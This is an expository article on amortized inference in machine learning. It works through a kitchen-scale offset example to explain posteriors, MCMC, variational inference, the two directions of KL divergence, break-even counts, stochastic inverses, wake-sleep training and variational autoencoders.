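# Amortized inference in machine learning

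## Bayesian posteriors and the idea of sharing computation

Amortized inference shares the computation of Bayesian analysis across many datasets. A Bayesian analysis uses data and a model of how the data arose to compute a probability distribution over the unknown quantities. This can take minutes or days, and it has to be repeated in full for each new dataset. An amortized method does most of the computation once, in advance, usually by training a neural network. The trained network then returns an approximate answer for each new dataset, often in a fraction of a second. Researchers use such networks to analyze gravitational-wave signals, radio images, ocean temperatures and reaction times in psychology experiments. The variational autoencoder, a standard model for learning to generate images and other data, also uses amortized inference.

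Whether amortization is worthwhile depends partly on how many datasets will be analyzed and partly on the network's errors, which can recur across datasets because the same network is used for all of them. Both points are easiest to see in an example small enough to solve by hand.

### A posterior with a formula

A factory makes kitchen scales. Each scale has an unknown offset θ, in grams, by which it reads too high or too low. Past production suggests that offsets follow N(0, 1), the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This is the prior, the distribution over the unknown before any data. An inspector tests a scale once with a known weight and writes down the error x. That error is the offset plus random noise of variance 1, so x follows N(θ, 1) once θ is fixed. Read as a function of θ, this second distribution is the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two into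 the posterior, the distribution over θ after the data:

p(θ | x) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / p(x)

Leaving out constants, the numerator is exp(−θ²/2 − (x − θ)²/2). Completing the square turns the exponent into −(θ − x/2)² − x²/4. The last term does not involve θ, so the posterior is the Gaussian N(x/2, 1/2), with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. If the inspector records an error of 2 grams, the best estimate of the offset is 1 gram, halfway between the prior mean and the measurement because the two are equally precise. The standard deviation is about 0.7 grams for any reading.

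The denominator p(x), which statisticians call the evidence, is the integral of p(θ) p(x | θ) over every possible θ. The integral is easy in this example, where x follows N(0, 2), but few models are this simple. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives a harder example, in which n data points come from K clusters with unknown centres and nobody knows which point belongs to which cluster. The evidence is then a sum over every way of assigning points to clusters. Each term has a formula, but there are Kⁿ terms, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for three clusters and a hundred points. Some scientific models are harder still, because they exist only as simulators and have no usable expression even for the likelihood.

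### Two ways to approximate one posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from the posterior instead of deriving a formula for it. In the textbook form of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, the chain starts at some value of θ and repeatedly proposes a random step to a nearby value. If the posterior density is higher there, the chain moves. If it is lower, the chain moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the current one, and otherwise stays where it is for another turn. The evidence divides both densities, so it cancels from the ratio, which *Bayesian Inference in Epidemic Modelling* (2026) identifies as the key to the method. For the scale that read 2 grams, the chain accepts a proposed step from θ = 1 to θ = 2 with probability e⁻²/e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Over a long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *A Conceptual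 Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) stresses that a well-designed chain will eventually explore any distribution, and that the hard practical question is whether it does so in the time available.

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst picks a family of manageable distributions, such as all Gaussians N(m, s²), and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two densities q and p is

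KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(θ) log [q(θ) / p(θ)] dθ

The KL divergence is zero when q matches the posterior and positive otherwise. Computing it would again require the evidence, so the optimiser instead maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the average under q of log p(θ) + log p(x | θ) − log q(θ). Since log p(x) equals the ELBO plus the KL divergence from q to the posterior, and log p(x) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO lowers the KL divergence. For the scale, the ELBO is −m²/2 − (x − m)²/2 − s² + ½ log s², plus a constant. Setting its slopes in m and s² to zero gives m = x/2 and s² = 1/2, which is the exact posterior because the family contains it. Usually the family does not, and then even its best member only approximates the posterior. According to Blei and colleagues, MCMC takes more computation but its samples are exact in the limit, while variational inference tends to be faster but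 generally underestimates the posterior variance.

Now a second scale gives a reading of 2.1. Its posterior is N(1.05, 1/2), barely different from N(1, 1/2), but a standard MCMC run makes no use of the similarity and builds a new chain. The variational optimiser also starts a new search, because the two numbers it found for the first scale don't show how they should change with x. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call such algorithms memoryless, because answering the same query twice takes as much computation as answering two different queries. This hardly matters for a single analysis, but it matters a great deal for NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2. According to Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, the satellite takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, and each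 needs its own Bayesian estimate of carbon dioxide. At two minutes per estimate, one day's spectra would occupy a processor for nearly four years.

### The two directions of KL divergence

Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence changes its value. Between the prior N(0, 1) and the posterior N(1, 1/2) of the first scale, it is 0.60 when the average runs over the posterior and 1.15 when it runs over the prior. Both directions are zero when the approximation equals the posterior, but when the approximating family is too narrow to contain the posterior, minimizing each direction generally gives a different approximation.

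Let p be the true posterior and q the approximation. The forward divergence, KL(p ‖ q), averages log(p/q) over p, so the penalty is large wherever p has substantial probability and q has almost none. The best q therefore spreads to cover everything p covers. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), averages log(q/p) over q, so it penalizes q for placing probability where p is close to zero, while regions that q leaves out add nothing to the penalty.

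A posterior with two peaks shows the effect. It could arise if the inspector recorded the size of an error but not its sign. Suppose the posterior is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), and the approximation must be a single Gaussian. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) shows that the forward divergence is smallest for the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the target, which here is N(0, 10). The alternative is a Gaussian that covers only one peak. The two candidates score as follows, in natural-log units.

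| Approximation q | Forward, KL(p ‖ q) | Reverse, KL(q ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10), across both peaks | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| N(3, 1), on one peak | 8.31 | 0.69 |

The forward direction heavily penalises fitting a single peak, while the reverse direction favours it, with a penalty of log 2 for missing the other half. The wide Gaussian is densest at θ = 0, where its density is about 28 times that of the true posterior, so someone relying on it would take the least plausible offset between the peaks for the most likely. Someone relying on the narrow Gaussian would be confident of an offset near +3 and would be wrong half the time. Each well-separated peak is a local minimum of the reverse objective, so the peak it settles on can depend on where the optimiser starts. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates this with a similar pair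 of peaks.

Textbooks often state the contrast between forward and reverse KL as a rule, which is too strong. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) fitted one Gaussian by reverse KL to two equal peaks of variance 1 and varied the distance between them. They started the optimiser at one peak, which should have encouraged the Gaussian to stay there. It still moved to the midpoint when the separation was below about 5, and settled on a single peak at larger separations. This threshold grew with the width of the peaks. A reverse-KL approximation may therefore drop part of the posterior or blur it, depending on the geometry, and an analyst who sees only the fitted Gaussian cannot easily tell which has happened.

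### Learning the function from data to posterior

MCMC and per-problem variational inference treat x as fixed, whereas amortized inference learns a function that takes any x as input and returns an approximate posterior. The work shifts from finding each posterior to learning the function. The network that computes this function is called a recognition network, an encoder or an inference network. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues use decision theory to explain that a rule giving the best decision for every possible dataset also gives the lowest average loss over datasets, so one can search for the rule by minimising that average.

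For the scales, the rule is very simple. The network has to learn that the posterior mean is a straight line in x with slope 1/2, and that the posterior variance is 1/2 for every x. Suppose it outputs a Gaussian with mean wx and variance v, where w and v are adjustable numbers. Readings across the factory follow N(0, 2), so x² averages 2, and the forward KL divergence averaged over all readings comes to

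½ log(2v) + [1/2 + 2(w − 1/2)²] / (2v) − 1/2

The expression reaches its minimum of zero at w = 1/2 and v = 1/2. These two numbers, learned once, work for every scale the factory makes, and each new problem takes one multiplication. A realistic model needs a network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, because the function it has to reproduce is nonlinear and may have several outputs. The true posterior in such a model is also unknown, and training methods differ largely in how they get around that.

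The same small case shows where the errors come from. If training stops early, at w = 0.4, the network gives a mean of 0.8 for a reading of 2, when the right value is 1. It makes the same proportional error for every scale, and running it again gives the same answer. A chain that has run for too short a time also gives a wrong answer, but a fresh chain on the next scale will have a different error, and running either chain for longer will reduce its error. Errors can also arise for readings that are rare in training. A reading of 6 lies more than four standard deviations out under N(0, 2) and will almost never turn up. A straight line fitted to ordinary readings happens to be correct there too, but a flexible network may not be, and its errors there would add almost nothing to the average that training minimises.

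### What "amortized" means, and when training pays

To amortize a debt is to pay it off gradually. The word came into computer science through data structures. Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Computational Complexity*, used it for averaging the running time of operations over a whole sequence. His example is a stack, a pile of items that a program adds to and removes from at the top. In a sequence of m operations, each of which removes any number of items and then adds one, a single operation can take as many as m steps. The whole sequence takes at most 2m steps, because each operation adds only one item and the program can remove each item only once. Gershman and Goodman applied the word to the problem of flexibly reusing past inferences to answer related queries. Stuhlmüller and colleagues had approached this problem in 2013 with stored samples.

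The analogy with Tarjan's amortized analysis holds up fairly well. His method lets a program take extra time early in a sequence of operations and make it up later, and training a network does the same. But a proof about a data structure guarantees this for any sequence of operations, whereas a network makes up its training time only if enough problems arrive.

How many is enough follows from simple arithmetic. Let T be the cost of training, c the cost of solving one problem without the network, and a the cost of solving it with the network. After N problems the separate computations have cost Nc, and the network has cost T + Na. The two are equal when

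N = T / (c − a)

Suppose training the network takes 10 hours (36,000 seconds), and each problem then takes 0.1 seconds with the network or 120 seconds with MCMC. The break-even number of problems, N, is 36,000 / 119.9, or about 300.25, so the network saves time overall from the 301st problem onward. Training it would save time for a factory that tests a thousand scales, but not for one that tests fifty.

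The break-even count depends almost entirely on T and c. A network ten times faster would leave it at 301. If the MCMC run took ten minutes, the saving would start at the 61st problem, and if it took one second, the factory would need more than 40,000 scales. *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* (2026), which applies the formula to signals from a planned gravitational-wave detector, therefore plots the count for chains that take anything from a second to a week. *VROOM-SBI* (2026), which uses the formula for radio-telescope images, drops a from the denominator. It also notes that the training hours are on a graphics processor and the hours saved are on ordinary processors, which do not cost the same. As a result, a count in money can differ a good deal from a count in hours.

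The formula also assumes that the two answers are equally good. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) partly addresses this by measuring speed as effective sample size (the number of independent draws that a set of samples is worth) per unit of time. This corrects for the similarity between successive values in a Markov chain, but not for a network that produces independent draws from the wrong distribution. Reported counts range from fewer than five datasets to dozens, depending on the model and the methods compared.

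N counts only problems the trained network can answer. Suppose the factory changes supplier and the offsets now follow N(0, 4). The posterior mean becomes 0.8x and the variance 0.8, so the old network, with its slope of 1/2, is wrong for every new scale. The factory can train a new network, which takes another T, or it can train a larger network from the start that takes the prior variance as a second input, which makes T larger. Psychologists face the same choice when their experiments differ in design. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), a paper on a standard model of quick decisions, notes that training a separate network for each design takes a lot of computation and undermines the gains amortization was meant to bring.

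## Learning from stored samples and nearest neighbours

A table of stored simulations can replace a neural network as the function from data to posterior. Suppose the factory uses its model to simulate 10,000 scales and stores each offset and reading as a pair. When a real scale reads 2 grams, the inspector looks up the 100 pairs whose readings are closest to 2 and treats their offsets as draws from the posterior. Those readings lie within about 0.05 grams of 2, so the offsets have a mean near 1 and a variance near 1/2, the values given by Bayes' rule. The next scale requires only another lookup in the same table.

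Population geneticists developed this procedure around 2000 as approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), for models that exist only as simulators. It needs simulations that land close to the observation, which become rare when the observation consists of many numbers. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) splits the posterior into small pieces, so that each lookup involves only a few of the numbers.

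### Running a model backwards

Their method applies to Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of a probability model in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. The variables with arrows into x are the parents of x, and the joint distribution is the product of each variable's distribution given its parents. One of their examples is a model of how people perceive brightness. The illumination of a surface and its reflectance together determine its luminance, and the eye receives a noisy observation of the luminance. The arrows run from causes to observation, but the same joint distribution also factorises in the opposite order:

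p(observation) × p(luminance | observation) × p(reflectance | luminance) × p(illumination | luminance, reflectance)

Stuhlmüller and colleagues call the last three factors stochastic inverses. If these are known, one can start from an observation and sample a luminance, then a reflectance, then an illumination, which gives an exact draw from the posterior.

The algorithm builds the reversed network by placing the observations first, then adding the unknown variables one by one, starting with those nearest the observations. The parents of each new variable are a minimal set of the variables already in place that, once known, make it independent of the others in place. The diagram alone determines these independences, so this step needs no data.

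Leaving out a parent can prevent an inference network from representing the true posterior. Suppose two scales come from one production batch, which shifts both offsets, and the inspector tests each scale once. A high reading on the first scale should raise the estimate for the second, because it suggests a high batch. A common shortcut considers only the new variable's parents, children and children's other parents in the original model. When the algorithm adds the two offsets before the batch, the shortcut makes each offset depend only on its own reading. Webb, Goliński and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference*, show that such a network cannot represent the true posterior however flexible its parts are. They attribute the shortcut to Stuhlmüller and colleagues, whose printed algorithm instead uses the full independence test and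 would keep the connection between the offsets. The shortcut does appear in Paige and Wood (2016), in *Inference Networks for Sequential Monte Carlo in Graphical Models*.

### Estimating the inverses

If the variables are discrete, counting is enough to estimate p(x | parents). Among the stored samples with the given parent values, the estimate is the share that also have the given value of x. By the law of large numbers, it converges to the true probability as the number of samples grows. However, the number of samples per combination of parent values falls quickly as parents are added, since 15 binary parents already have 32,768 combinations.

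For continuous variables, Stuhlmüller and colleagues use nearest neighbours. Given new parent values z, the predictor works as follows:

1. Retrieve the k stored pairs (z⁽ʲ⁾, x⁽ʲ⁾) whose inputs z⁽ʲ⁾ are closest to z.
2. Fit a density q to the k outputs x⁽ʲ⁾, for example by centring a narrow Gaussian on each and averaging them.
3. Draw a sample from q.

The choice of k is a compromise between noise and bias. In the table of 10,000 scales, k = 5 estimates the posterior mean from only five draws, with a typical error of 0.3 grams. With k = 5,000, the neighbours of a reading of 2 range from about 0 to 4, and because readings near 0 are the most common, the average offset is about 0.55 instead of 1.

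Convergence requires the conditional distribution to change smoothly with its input. Formally, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that

KL(p(x | z₁) ‖ p(x | z₂)) < ε whenever z₁ and z₂ are less than δ apart.

The scales satisfy this condition. The KL divergence between the posteriors for two readings is (z₁ − z₂)²/4, so readings within 0.2 grams of each other have posteriors that differ by less than 0.01. The method can then reach any desired accuracy if the number of neighbours grows without limit while all of them lie within δ of the new input. Both happen if k increases with the number of stored samples, but more slowly. Stuhlmüller and colleagues note that how fast k can grow depends on the distribution and may be hard to determine. Biau, Cérou and Guyader (2012), in *New Insights Into Approximate Bayesian Computation*, prove a similar result for ABC, where k must tend to infinity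 while k/N, the share of the N simulations that the method keeps, tends to zero.

### Why old posteriors can train new inverses

A table of simulations from the prior has few entries near data that the prior makes unlikely. If a scale reads 6 grams, the 100 nearest neighbours would be the 100 largest readings in the table. These average about 3.8 grams, so the lookup would estimate the offset at about 1.9 grams instead of 3. Posterior samples from earlier problems could fill such gaps, but each set is conditioned on one particular observation, and it is not obvious that the samples are valid for any other.

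Stuhlmüller and colleagues prove that they are. In a Bayesian network, a variable is independent of everything that does not descend from it once its parents are fixed. In the reversed network the observations y are root nodes, meaning that they have no parents and descend from nothing. It follows that, for every unknown xᵢ,

p(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ, y) = p(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Samples from the posteriors for different observations therefore follow the same local conditional distributions, so an analyst can pool them. In the original direction, however, an observation changes the distribution of a cause given its parents, so the conditionals learned for one observation are generally wrong for the next.

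The theorem covers only parent values that have positive probability under the posterior that supplied the samples. If MCMC has produced samples for a brightness observation of 10, they all contain the value 10, so they carry no information about luminance when the observation is 20. They do contain a range of luminances, so the estimate of reflectance given luminance remains useful for any observation whose plausible luminances fall in that range. Samples are therefore reused mainly in the parts of the network furthest from the data.

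### Inverse MCMC

With a finite table the inverses are only approximate, and samples drawn directly from them are biased. Inverse MCMC uses them instead as proposals for a Metropolis-Hastings chain. Before any problem arrives, the algorithm builds one reversed network for each unknown variable, with that variable last, and estimates its inverses. For each problem it then repeats three steps:

1. Pick one of the reversed networks at random, and a block size up to a fixed maximum.
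2. Redraw that many variables at the end of the network, one after another, from the learned inverses, and leave the others as they are.
3. Accept the new state x′ in place of the old state x with probability min(1, [p(x′, y) q(x)] / [p(x, y) q(x′)]), where q is the probability that the inverses propose the block's values.

The random-step chain described earlier needed no q, because its steps were equally likely in both directions. Here, including q in the acceptance rule corrects for the bias in the learned inverse. Suppose the learned inverse for the scale that read 2 grams is N(0.8, 1/2) and the posterior is N(1, 1/2). The chain accepts every proposal to move upward, but accepts a move from θ = 1 to θ = 0.5 with probability e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. The rejections keep it longer at high values, so its long-run average is 1 rather than 0.8. This is an early case of refinement, in which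 extra computation on one problem starts from the learned answer.

If the inverses are exact, the ratio is always 1 and every proposal is accepted. Stuhlmüller and colleagues prove that, as training samples accumulate, the method converges to Gibbs sampling when each block contains one variable. Gibbs sampling is a standard form of MCMC that redraws each variable from its exact distribution given all the others. When one block contains every variable, the method converges to exact sampling from the posterior.

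### What the experiments found

The main test used a triangular grid of 120 binary variables, which Stuhlmüller and colleagues took from a network in a 2008 inference competition. Roughly half of the dependencies in the original were deterministic, and the researchers changed these to hold 99% of the time. They treated 15 variables as observed, set them to random values to create 20 problems, and ran Gibbs sampling on each to produce approximate posterior samples.

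Stuhlmüller and colleagues then trained the inverses on ten problems and tested them on another. With few training samples, blocks of up to 20 variables did worse than plain Gibbs sampling, because the chain rejected too many of the large proposals. As the number of samples rose towards 1,000 per training problem, acceptance improved and the same large blocks reached accurate answers faster. Holding the total number of samples fixed and spreading them over 15 problems instead of 5 made little difference. This is what one would expect from the theorem about reuse, although they caution that the result might differ where posteriors are sparser.

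They tested the nearest-neighbour predictor on the brightness model. After training it on simulations from the prior, they drew 1,000 samples by Inverse MCMC and compared each variable's distribution with the output of JAGS, a widely used program for Gibbs sampling. The discrepancy fell towards zero as the table grew from ten samples to 100,000. The predictor therefore works on this model, but the model has only three unknowns, which makes it an easy case for a lookup.

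A broader comparison covered 216 competition networks of up to 500 variables. Inverse MCMC frequently had a lower error than Gibbs sampling over 20 minutes of computing. The comparison gives little evidence about amortization, however, because Stuhlmüller and colleagues trained and tested each network on the same observed values. They confirm this in their reply to the referees, published in NeurIPS's *Learning Stochastic Inverses Reviews*, and explain that the competition supplied only one set. One referee objected that the blocks were small enough to sample exactly without any learning. Stuhlmüller and colleagues replied that they aimed to turn existing samplers into fast recognition models, not to solve problems beyond the reach of existing methods. They also left open when the time saved would exceed the time spent on training, so the paper gives no break-even count.

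### Where lookup stops working

A lookup needs far more samples as the number of inputs grows. Biau and colleagues calculate that, when the densities are smooth and the analyst chooses k well, the squared error of the ABC estimate shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(m+p+4)). Here N is the number of simulations, m is the number of values in the observation, which must be above 4, and p is the number of unknowns. With one unknown and m = 5, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 300 times as many simulations. With m = 20, it takes about 1.8 million times as many. An analyst can save simulations by concentrating new ones on parameter values that suit the observation, but *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) points out that this gives up amortization.

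Splitting the posterior into local pieces helps only if the pieces are small, and in many ordinary models they are not. Paige and Wood give the example of fitting a curve with three unknown coefficients. Once the data are known, every coefficient depends on every data point and on the other coefficients, so the reversed network has no small pieces.

Near-deterministic dependencies cause a different problem. If two variables almost always agree, Gibbs sampling can rarely change one without the other, so it gets stuck in part of the posterior. Stuhlmüller and colleagues found that training directly on Gibbs samples became infeasible as dependencies approached certainty. Training on samples from the prior avoids this. Another solution is to start with a loosened network, in which every probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and use the sampler trained at each stage to produce training samples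 for a stricter network. If a continuous variable is an exact function of its parents, the smoothness condition also fails, because the KL divergence between point masses at two different values is infinite.

Neural networks reduced some of these problems. In *Meta-Learning MCMC Proposals* (2017), Wang, Moore and colleagues trained a network to propose new values for blocks of variables on the same 120-variable grid. With 10,000 training samples, it did about as well per sweep of the variables as Inverse MCMC did with 100,000. It also kept working when a different set of variables was observed, whereas Inverse MCMC has to relearn its inverses. Determinism was still a problem, and on 180 other grids the network's advantage over Gibbs sampling shrank as the share of deterministic dependencies rose.

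Paige and Wood kept the reversed network but replaced the table with neural networks, which they trained on simulations generated as needed. A network can interpolate between distant examples, and its size does not grow with the number of simulations. On the curve-fitting problem, a single trained network took whole datasets as input and produced curves close to those from a long MCMC run, though slightly more spread out. Goodman also moved to neural networks. Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman (2016), in *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, describe a system in which neural networks supply the distributions for each random choice in a model, and the user need not reverse the model.

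More recent work combines stored simulations with a trained network. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues, 2025) uses TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network (PFN). TabPFN is a transformer trained in advance on synthetic tables of data. It takes a table of simulations and the real observation and returns a posterior, without any training on the simulator itself. Since TabPFN works well only up to about 10,000 rows, the method keeps just the simulations nearest to the observation. A plain lookup treats all neighbours as if they matched the observation exactly, while the transformer can also use how parameters vary with the data within the neighbourhood.

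On standard test problems with only 100 simulations, the TabPFN-based method was usually much more accurate than networks trained from scratch. With 100,000 simulations, using only the nearest rows gave clearly better posteriors than using the whole table. But each posterior takes longer to compute, because the transformer handles one parameter at a time and processes the table again. When the observation had more features than TabPFN supports, a network trained specifically for the simulator was more accurate.

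## Training a recognition network together with a generative model

The methods described so far assume that the generative model is already specified. A researcher with thousands of images of handwritten digits has no such model and wants to learn one from the images. Learning it involves inference, because adjusting the model to fit an image requires an estimate of the hidden variables behind that image. These estimates go out of date whenever the model changes, so a separate MCMC run for each image would have to be repeated many times. A recognition network can supply the estimates with little computation, provided that its training keeps pace with the changes in the generative model.

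Here x is one data point, such as an image, and z stands for its hidden variables, which take the place of the offset θ in the scale example. The generative model defines p(z) and p(x | z), and the recognition network outputs q(z | x), an approximation to the posterior p(z | x).

### The Helmholtz machine

*The Helmholtz Machine* (Dayan, Hinton and colleagues, 1995) describes an early design of this kind. A model with many hidden units can generate the same pattern in exponentially many ways, too many to add up their probabilities. Dayan and colleagues therefore train the model to maximise a lower bound on the probability of the data.

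The network consists of layers of units that are either on (1) or off (0), with the data in the bottom layer. Two separate sets of connections join the layers. The generative connections run downwards and turn hidden states into data, while the recognition connections run upwards and turn data into hidden states. In both directions a unit v turns on with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−b_v − Σ_u s_u w_uv))

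where s_u is the state of unit u in the neighbouring layer, w_uv is the weight on the connection from u to v, and b_v is a constant for unit v.

Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995) explain the training goal as data compression in *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks*. An event of probability r takes −log₂ r bits to transmit. Suppose that two settings of the hidden units could each have produced a given image, and that transmitting the image takes 4 bits with either setting. If the sender picks one of the two at random instead of always using the same one, the net number of bits falls to 3, because the choice can carry one bit of other information. The image's total probability, 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, also implies 3 bits. The recognition network should therefore spread its probability over all the plausible settings, in proportion to their posterior probability, rather than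 concentrate it on the one that takes the fewest bits. The formula for the average net number of bits is the same as the one physicists use for Helmholtz free energy. Hinton and colleagues call it a curious coincidence that Hermann von Helmholtz also proposed that perception relies on a generative model.

### The two phases of wake-sleep

The wake-sleep algorithm alternates between two phases. In each phase, one set of connections determines the states of the units while the other set learns.

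In the wake phase, the recognition connections run. They take a real data point and sample a state for every hidden unit, one layer at a time. The algorithm then changes only the generative weights, by the rule

Δw_kj = ε s_k (s_j − p_j)

Here unit k is in the layer above unit j, ε is a small learning rate, and p_j is the probability that unit j is on according to the generative connections. If unit j is on and p_j is 0.3, the weight from each active unit in the layer above rises by 0.7ε, which makes the model more likely to reproduce that state. On average, this step raises log p(x, z) for x from the real data and z drawn from q(z | x).

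In the sleep phase, the generative connections run from the top layer down to the data layer. They produce a simulated data point, which Hinton and colleagues call a fantasy, and the hidden states that caused it. The algorithm then changes only the recognition weights, using the wake-phase rule with the two networks' roles swapped, to make the recognition network more likely to recover those hidden states from the fantasy. This is supervised learning because the true hidden states are known.

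The scales give a simple case. Suppose a new production line makes scales whose offsets follow N(μ, 1) with unknown μ, and their readings average 4 grams. The model starts with μ = 0, and the recognition network has learned the matching posterior mean, x/2. In the wake phase the inferred offsets average 2, so μ moves to 2. In the sleep phase the recognition network trains on readings simulated with μ = 2 and learns the new posterior mean, (x + 2)/2. The next wake phase moves μ to 3, the one after that to 3.5, and the process settles at 4. (The real algorithm takes a small step in each phase and does not run either one to completion.)

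Hinton and colleagues tested the algorithm on 4 × 4 pixel images of vertical or horizontal bars. After training on two million examples, the model generated such images with almost exactly the right probabilities. They also trained one network for each of the ten digits, on 700 images per digit, and assigned each new image to the digit whose network described it in the fewest bits. The error rate was 4.8%, against 6.7% for nearest neighbours and 5.6% for a supervised network, even though they had tuned the supervised network on the test data.

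### What the sleep phase minimises

The sleep phase minimises the average of −log q(z | x) over pairs (z, x) drawn from the generative model. Each pair has probability p(x) p(z | x), and adding and subtracting log p(z | x) splits the average in two:

E_p(z,x)[−log q(z | x)] = E_p(x)[KL(p(z | x) ‖ q(z | x))] + E_p(x)[H(p(z | x))]

H is the entropy of the true posterior, which measures how uncertain z remains once x is known. It does not depend on the recognition weights, so reducing the left side reduces the forward KL divergence, from the true posterior to the approximate one, averaged over data that the model generates. The derivation does not require the evidence, the gradient of p or posterior samples for real data. It also holds when the model is a fixed scientific simulator, which the next section covers.

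With the recognition network fixed, the wake phase raises the ELBO on real data. The ELBO is lower than log p(x) by the reverse divergence, KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)). The wake and sleep phases therefore differ in both the direction of the KL divergence and the data over which they average it. An improvement in one phase can make the other phase's objective worse. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, object that the algorithm has no single consistent objective, so it is not guaranteed to improve the bound.

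How much the lack of a common objective matters in practice is less clear. If the recognition network can represent the true posterior exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same point. In *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow*, Le, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018) report no experiment in which this lack alone caused a problem. They attribute the failures they did see to the data used to train the recognition network.

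The original recognition network cannot represent every posterior, because it samples the units in a layer independently. Suppose a high reading could come from a faulty scale or from a heavy test weight, but is unlikely to come from both. Learning that the test weight was heavy then makes a fault less likely. This effect is called explaining away, and independent units cannot represent it. The wake phase partly compensates, because when two generative models fit the data equally well, it favours the one whose posterior is closer to what the recognition network can output. In the bars experiment, the remaining divergence was only 0.08 bits. But this form of compensation also means that the recognition network's limitations affect which generative model the algorithm learns.

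### Early in training

Hinton and colleagues noted that fantasies look little like real data at the start of training. In the scale example, the first model has μ = 0 and simulates readings from N(0, 2). Fewer than one in 400 simulated readings exceeds 4 grams, but half of the real readings do. A flexible recognition network would therefore have almost no training data in the range that contains half of the real readings.

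Le and colleagues show how wake-sleep can get stuck. Their data came from 20 clusters centred at 0, 10, 20, ..., 190, each with a standard deviation of 5. The cluster probabilities were the only unknown part of the generative model, and they started far from the truth, with nearly all the weight on the first few clusters. Wake-sleep ended up with no probability on the last ten. The recognition network had correctly learned the posterior of the wrong model, so it never assigned a data point to those clusters. The wake phase learns only from the recognition network's samples, so it did not raise their probability again. Both phases had reached a stable point, and more training would not have helped.

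Reweighted wake-sleep addresses this by training the recognition network on real data. Bornschein and Bengio (2014), in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, draw K samples z₁, …, z_K from q(z | x) for a real x and give each one the weight

ω_k = p(x, z_k) / q(z_k | x)

The weights, scaled to add up to one, correct for the difference between the recognition network's distribution and the posterior. Both networks then learn from the weighted samples. The recognition step still reduces the forward KL divergence, but now on real data. The estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks as K grows. When K = 1, the generative step is the same as the original wake phase. Bornschein and Bengio found that five or ten samples were enough for good results. For a model with one layer of 200 hidden units, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) fell from 116.3 with wake-sleep to 103.1 with the reweighted version.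 It fell to 95.0 when they also gave the recognition network a more flexible form, which fits the earlier point about independent units.

The reweighted version also lost some of the 20 clusters when it used two samples per data point, because the weighted samples still come from the recognition network. Le and colleagues fixed this by drawing 20% of the samples uniformly from all clusters. When they instead started the model with equal cluster probabilities, which made fantasies closer to the data, training on fantasies worked better than training on weighted real data.

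### The variational autoencoder and its objective

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, and Rezende and his co-authors independently found a way to train both networks on the ELBO. For any value of z, the rules of probability give log p(x) = log p(x, z) − log p(z | x). Averaging both sides over z drawn from q(z | x), and adding and subtracting log q(z | x), gives

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)] + E_q[log q(z | x) − log p(z | x)]

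The last term is KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)), which is never negative. The term before it is therefore a lower bound on log p(x), the ELBO. Writing p(x, z) as p(z) p(x | z) rearranges the bound into two parts:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction term is high when hidden variables sampled for x make x likely. The KL term penalises the recognition network when its output differs from the prior. The recognition network encodes x into z and the generative network decodes z back into x, so together they resemble an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. When both are neural networks, the model is a variational autoencoder (VAE). *On Unifying Deep Generative Models* (2017) describes the VAE as an extension of the wake phase that also trains the recognition network.

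### The reparameterisation trick

Training by gradient ascent requires the gradient of the ELBO with respect to the recognition network's weights. This gradient is awkward to compute because those weights determine the distribution from which z is sampled. The general solution, the score-function estimator or REINFORCE, multiplies the quantity being averaged, f(z), by the gradient of log q(z | x). The resulting estimate is correct on average but very noisy.

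The reparameterisation trick moves the randomness to a source that has no adjustable weights. If q(z | x) is the Gaussian N(m, s²), one can write

z = m + sε, with ε drawn from N(0, 1)

For a fixed ε, z = m + sε changes smoothly with m and s. The gradient of the average of f(z) over ε can therefore be found by averaging the gradients for each value of ε. These gradients are f′(m + sε) with respect to m and ε f′(m + sε) with respect to s, and ordinary backpropagation can compute both.

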